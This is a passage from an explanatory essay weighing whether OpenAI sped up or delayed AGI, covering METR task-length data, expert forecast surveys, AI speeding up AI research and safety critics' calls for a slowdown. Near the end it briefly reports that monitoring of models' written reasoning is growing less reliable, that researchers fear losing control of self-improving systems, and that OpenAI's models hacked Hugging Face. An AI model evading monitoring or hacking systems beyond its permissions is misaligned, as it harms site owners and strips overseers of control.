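The first argument for the opposite view is that ChatGPT showed investors that people would pay for AI, and the revenue has gone back into larger computers. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, or fifteenfold over the two years. In the first part of 2026 it was growing eightfold a year, mostly because of Anthropic.

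The systems improved along with the budgets. METR measures AI models by the length of the programming tasks they can complete, where length means the time a human programmer would need. Understanding AI, a newsletter, lists some of the results:

| Model | Released | Task length for a human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
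| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From the original ChatGPT to Opus 4.6, the length grew 1,440-fold in a little over three years, doubling about every four months. OpenAI built four of the five models in the table.

Chollet would say that this measures skill rather than intelligence. The better evidence against him is that OpenAI also released the first reasoning model, and reasoning was what he said LLMs lacked. Epoch AI checked four measures of AI capability for a change of pace. On three of them, the data best fit separate trends for models with and without reasoning, with the reasoning models starting higher and improving roughly two to three times as fast. The fourth showed no acceleration. Several things changed in the same few months, including how much computing power models used when answering, so reasoning may not explain all of the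 improvement.

OpenAI also doesn't deserve all the credit for reasoning models. DeepSeek had published the core of its own method seven months before OpenAI released o1. As with the rush, OpenAI may only have sped up the change.

This limits how much time OpenAI could have saved. Suppose that LLMs do lead to AGI, that OpenAI set off the boom two years early, and that the boom made progress three times as fast. The field then does in eight months what would have taken two years, and AGI arrives sixteen months sooner. However fast the boom, a two-year head start can't save more than two years. People who say OpenAI brought AGI forward by a decade have the same problem as Chollet, because they must assume that nobody else would have started the boom for a very long time.

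Hassabis told Abram that ideally the best scientists would have worked together on the last stages of AGI, in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and made sure they understood each step. He thought this might have taken a decade or even two longer. He also said that the commercial race has made progress much faster.

Hassabis's estimate is nearly the opposite of Chollet's and just as informal. It also compares the race with an ideal. Without OpenAI, there would probably have been a somewhat later race among Google, Anthropic, Meta and Chinese labs, so his ten or twenty years can't be a measure of OpenAI's effect.

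### What experts forecast before and after ChatGPT

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asked published AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It ran the survey a few months before ChatGPT's release and again about a year after. In 2022, the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2060. In 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part, the date was 2047, thirteen years earlier.

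Researchers can forecast an earlier date for AGI without AGI arriving any sooner, so this shift does not by itself show that OpenAI sped up progress. ChatGPT ran on a kind of model OpenAI had already built, and many researchers learned from its release how far the technology had come. They would have had reason to move their forecasts even if ChatGPT had attracted no money and changed nobody's plans.

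AGI forecasts also shift back and forth more than the real arrival date plausibly can. Several people who publish forecasts moved theirs later during 2025 and then earlier again in early 2026.

The answers depend heavily on the wording too. The 2023 survey also asked when every occupation could be fully automated, which is nearly the same question. The combined answer was 2116, 69 years later than the answer about tasks, so a thirteen-year difference between two surveys looks less impressive.

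The most recent large survey shows how hard such results are to compare. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts that a panel made in April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records.

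The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the panel gave an 80% chance, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier survey's 2047. If we treat the median answers as one person's opinion, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 50% = 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. The panel put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so it would reach 62.5% in the late 2050s. On this rough calculation, the 2026 panel looks about as cautious as the researchers of 2022.

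That doesn't mean experts have returned to their old views, because the two groups consisted of different people and were asked about different things. Comparing the same people over time is more reliable, and it shows a modest move the other way. In mid-2025, the Institute asked its panel to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among those who answered again nine months later, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

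Even these forecasters may have underestimated the pace of progress. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 an AI model would be able to complete software tasks up to 3.4 hours long with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, METR reported a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Some people at the labs expect AGI much sooner than the panel does. In an interview with Harry Stebbings, also transcribed by Versolexis, Hassabis said there was a very good chance of AGI within five years, defining it as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind.

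None of these surveys included a question about when AGI would have arrived without OpenAI. Chollet's claim depends on that date, and even a well-informed estimate of it would be guesswork.

### AI that speeds up AI research

METR's November 2026 assessment is the best available evidence on whether LLMs are speeding up AI research. METR found that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. For the assessment, a small team spent eleven weeks at the company and interviewed about fifteen employees.

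The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

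METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thought other factors had probably helped in late 2025. AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that METR had found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

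Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argued in three steps that a doubling of progress means a much larger increase in researchers' speed.

1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must account for all of the acceleration. With an invented split in which compute used to supply 40% of progress and algorithms 60%, doubling the total means that algorithms must supply 160%, or 2.7 times as much as before.
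2. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from experiments, which also need compute. If the two matter equally and only the first increases, the increase has to be squared. An improvement of two to three times therefore takes four to nine times as much work from researchers.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more work.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated the speedup at about ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff had informally reported about twelve times. She added that if the acceleration is self-reinforcing, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

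There are reasons to be cautious about such large numbers. Thomas Kwa, also of METR, explained that if half of a researcher's time goes on things other than writing code, and code can't replace them, even instant coding can at most double the output. Making the coding ten times as fast would give 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8 times the output. Staff who report a twelvefold gain may be thinking of the tasks where AI helps most.

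### When a detour saves time

METR's estimate matters to Chollet's claim even if he is right about LLMs. If LLMs make research faster, they may help researchers find whatever replaces them, and could save the field more time than it lost by pursuing them.

Suppose that finding and developing the right approach to AGI takes ten years at the pace of research before LLMs. If the field starts at once, it finishes in ten years. Now suppose it first spends four years on LLMs and makes no progress on the right approach, but the LLMs then double the speed of research. The ten years of work takes five, so AGI arrives after nine years, one year sooner.

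The longest detour that doesn't cause a delay is:

> break-even detour = work remaining × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up)

For ten years of remaining work, this gives:

| Speed-up of research | Break-even detour |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0.9 years |
| 1.4 times | 2.9 years |
| 2 times | 5 years |
| 3 times | 6.7 years |

The break-even point also grows with the amount of work remaining. If the missing part of AGI is very hard, as Chollet thought, tools that speed up research justify a longer detour. The detour is more likely to be a loss if the missing part is easy, but in that case there is less reason to expect AGI to be far off now.

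The speed-up is the weak point in this argument. METR measured how quickly one company improves LLMs on well-specified tasks. That company has an established method, plenty of computing power and scores it can use to check at once whether a change has helped. Someone looking for a different way for machines to learn has none of these at first. Epoch AI tested the latest models on its own research tasks and found that they tended to reuse existing ideas, but such a search needs new ones. The speed-up for that work may be closer to 1.1 than to 2, in which case it would not yet have made up for a three-year detour.

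It could rise. Whatever the idea, much of a research project is writing code, running experiments and finding out why they failed. Tworek's company is already betting that small teams with AI agents can find a successor to the transformer. Chollet's lab can use the same agents, which were not for sale in 2022.

But a lab with much faster research may use the extra speed only to build better LLMs, because those make money. The field would then travel further along the off-ramp and get back no sooner. Whether the detour proves worthwhile depends partly on whether people who want to try other approaches can use the best tools, and the leading labs keep their strongest models to themselves.

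### Whether a delay would be bad

Many people who worry about AI safety would have welcomed a delay, but they blame OpenAI for a race that brings dangerous systems sooner.

When Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, left Google in May 2023, he told the New York Times that the company had been a "proper steward" of the technology until Microsoft put a chatbot into its Bing search engine and forced Google to compete. That chatbot ran on an OpenAI model. Two months earlier, shortly after the release of GPT-4, thousands of people had signed an open letter that warned of an "out-of-control race" between AI labs and asked them to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months.

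Soon after ChatGPT's release, Hassabis told TIME that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things". By June 2026, he called the competitive environment the most ferocious in history and worried about a "race to the bottom" among the labs (Stanford GSB, 2026).

*OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (Deutscher, 2026) reported in September that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had also called on the leading labs to voluntarily slow their work until the industry has safety standards. He thought current safeguards might not be enough for future models, and he said that OpenAI's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning was becoming less reliable. Brinsa noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry slowdown the same month.

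METR's estimate made these calls more urgent. In *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, Kahn (2026) described a "quieter sense of panic" among researchers who think AI may soon build its own successors without human help. They fear the labs would lose control of systems that improve faster than anyone can check them.

Chollet and these critics disagree about whether OpenAI sped up or slowed progress toward AGI, but they could both be partly right, since OpenAI may have hastened powerful LLM-based agents while delaying AGI as Chollet defines it. The safety critics would still have reason to worry, because an agent can do harm without meeting Chollet's definition. OpenAI's models have already hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

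The value of extra time also depends on how people use it. Years spent studying LLMs are good preparation if LLMs lead to AGI, but some of that safety research may not carry over if something very different replaces them. For example, checking a model's written reasoning works only for systems that reason in writing. In that case, a delay of five to ten years could provide less than five to ten years of useful preparation.

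Hassabis sees two advantages in how AI has developed that a slower, more private route to AGI would have lacked. Ordinary people can use systems only three to six months behind those in the labs, which gives society time to adjust in small steps. Millions of users also find faults that no company would find in its own tests.

The main harm from a delay is that people wait longer for any benefits AGI would bring, such as treatments for diseases. Hassabis thinks narrower systems could have provided many of these benefits in the meantime. His example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which more than three million scientists now use. If he is right, the world would have lost less from a late AGI than Chollet's complaint suggests, provided that researchers had spent the extra years on such tools.
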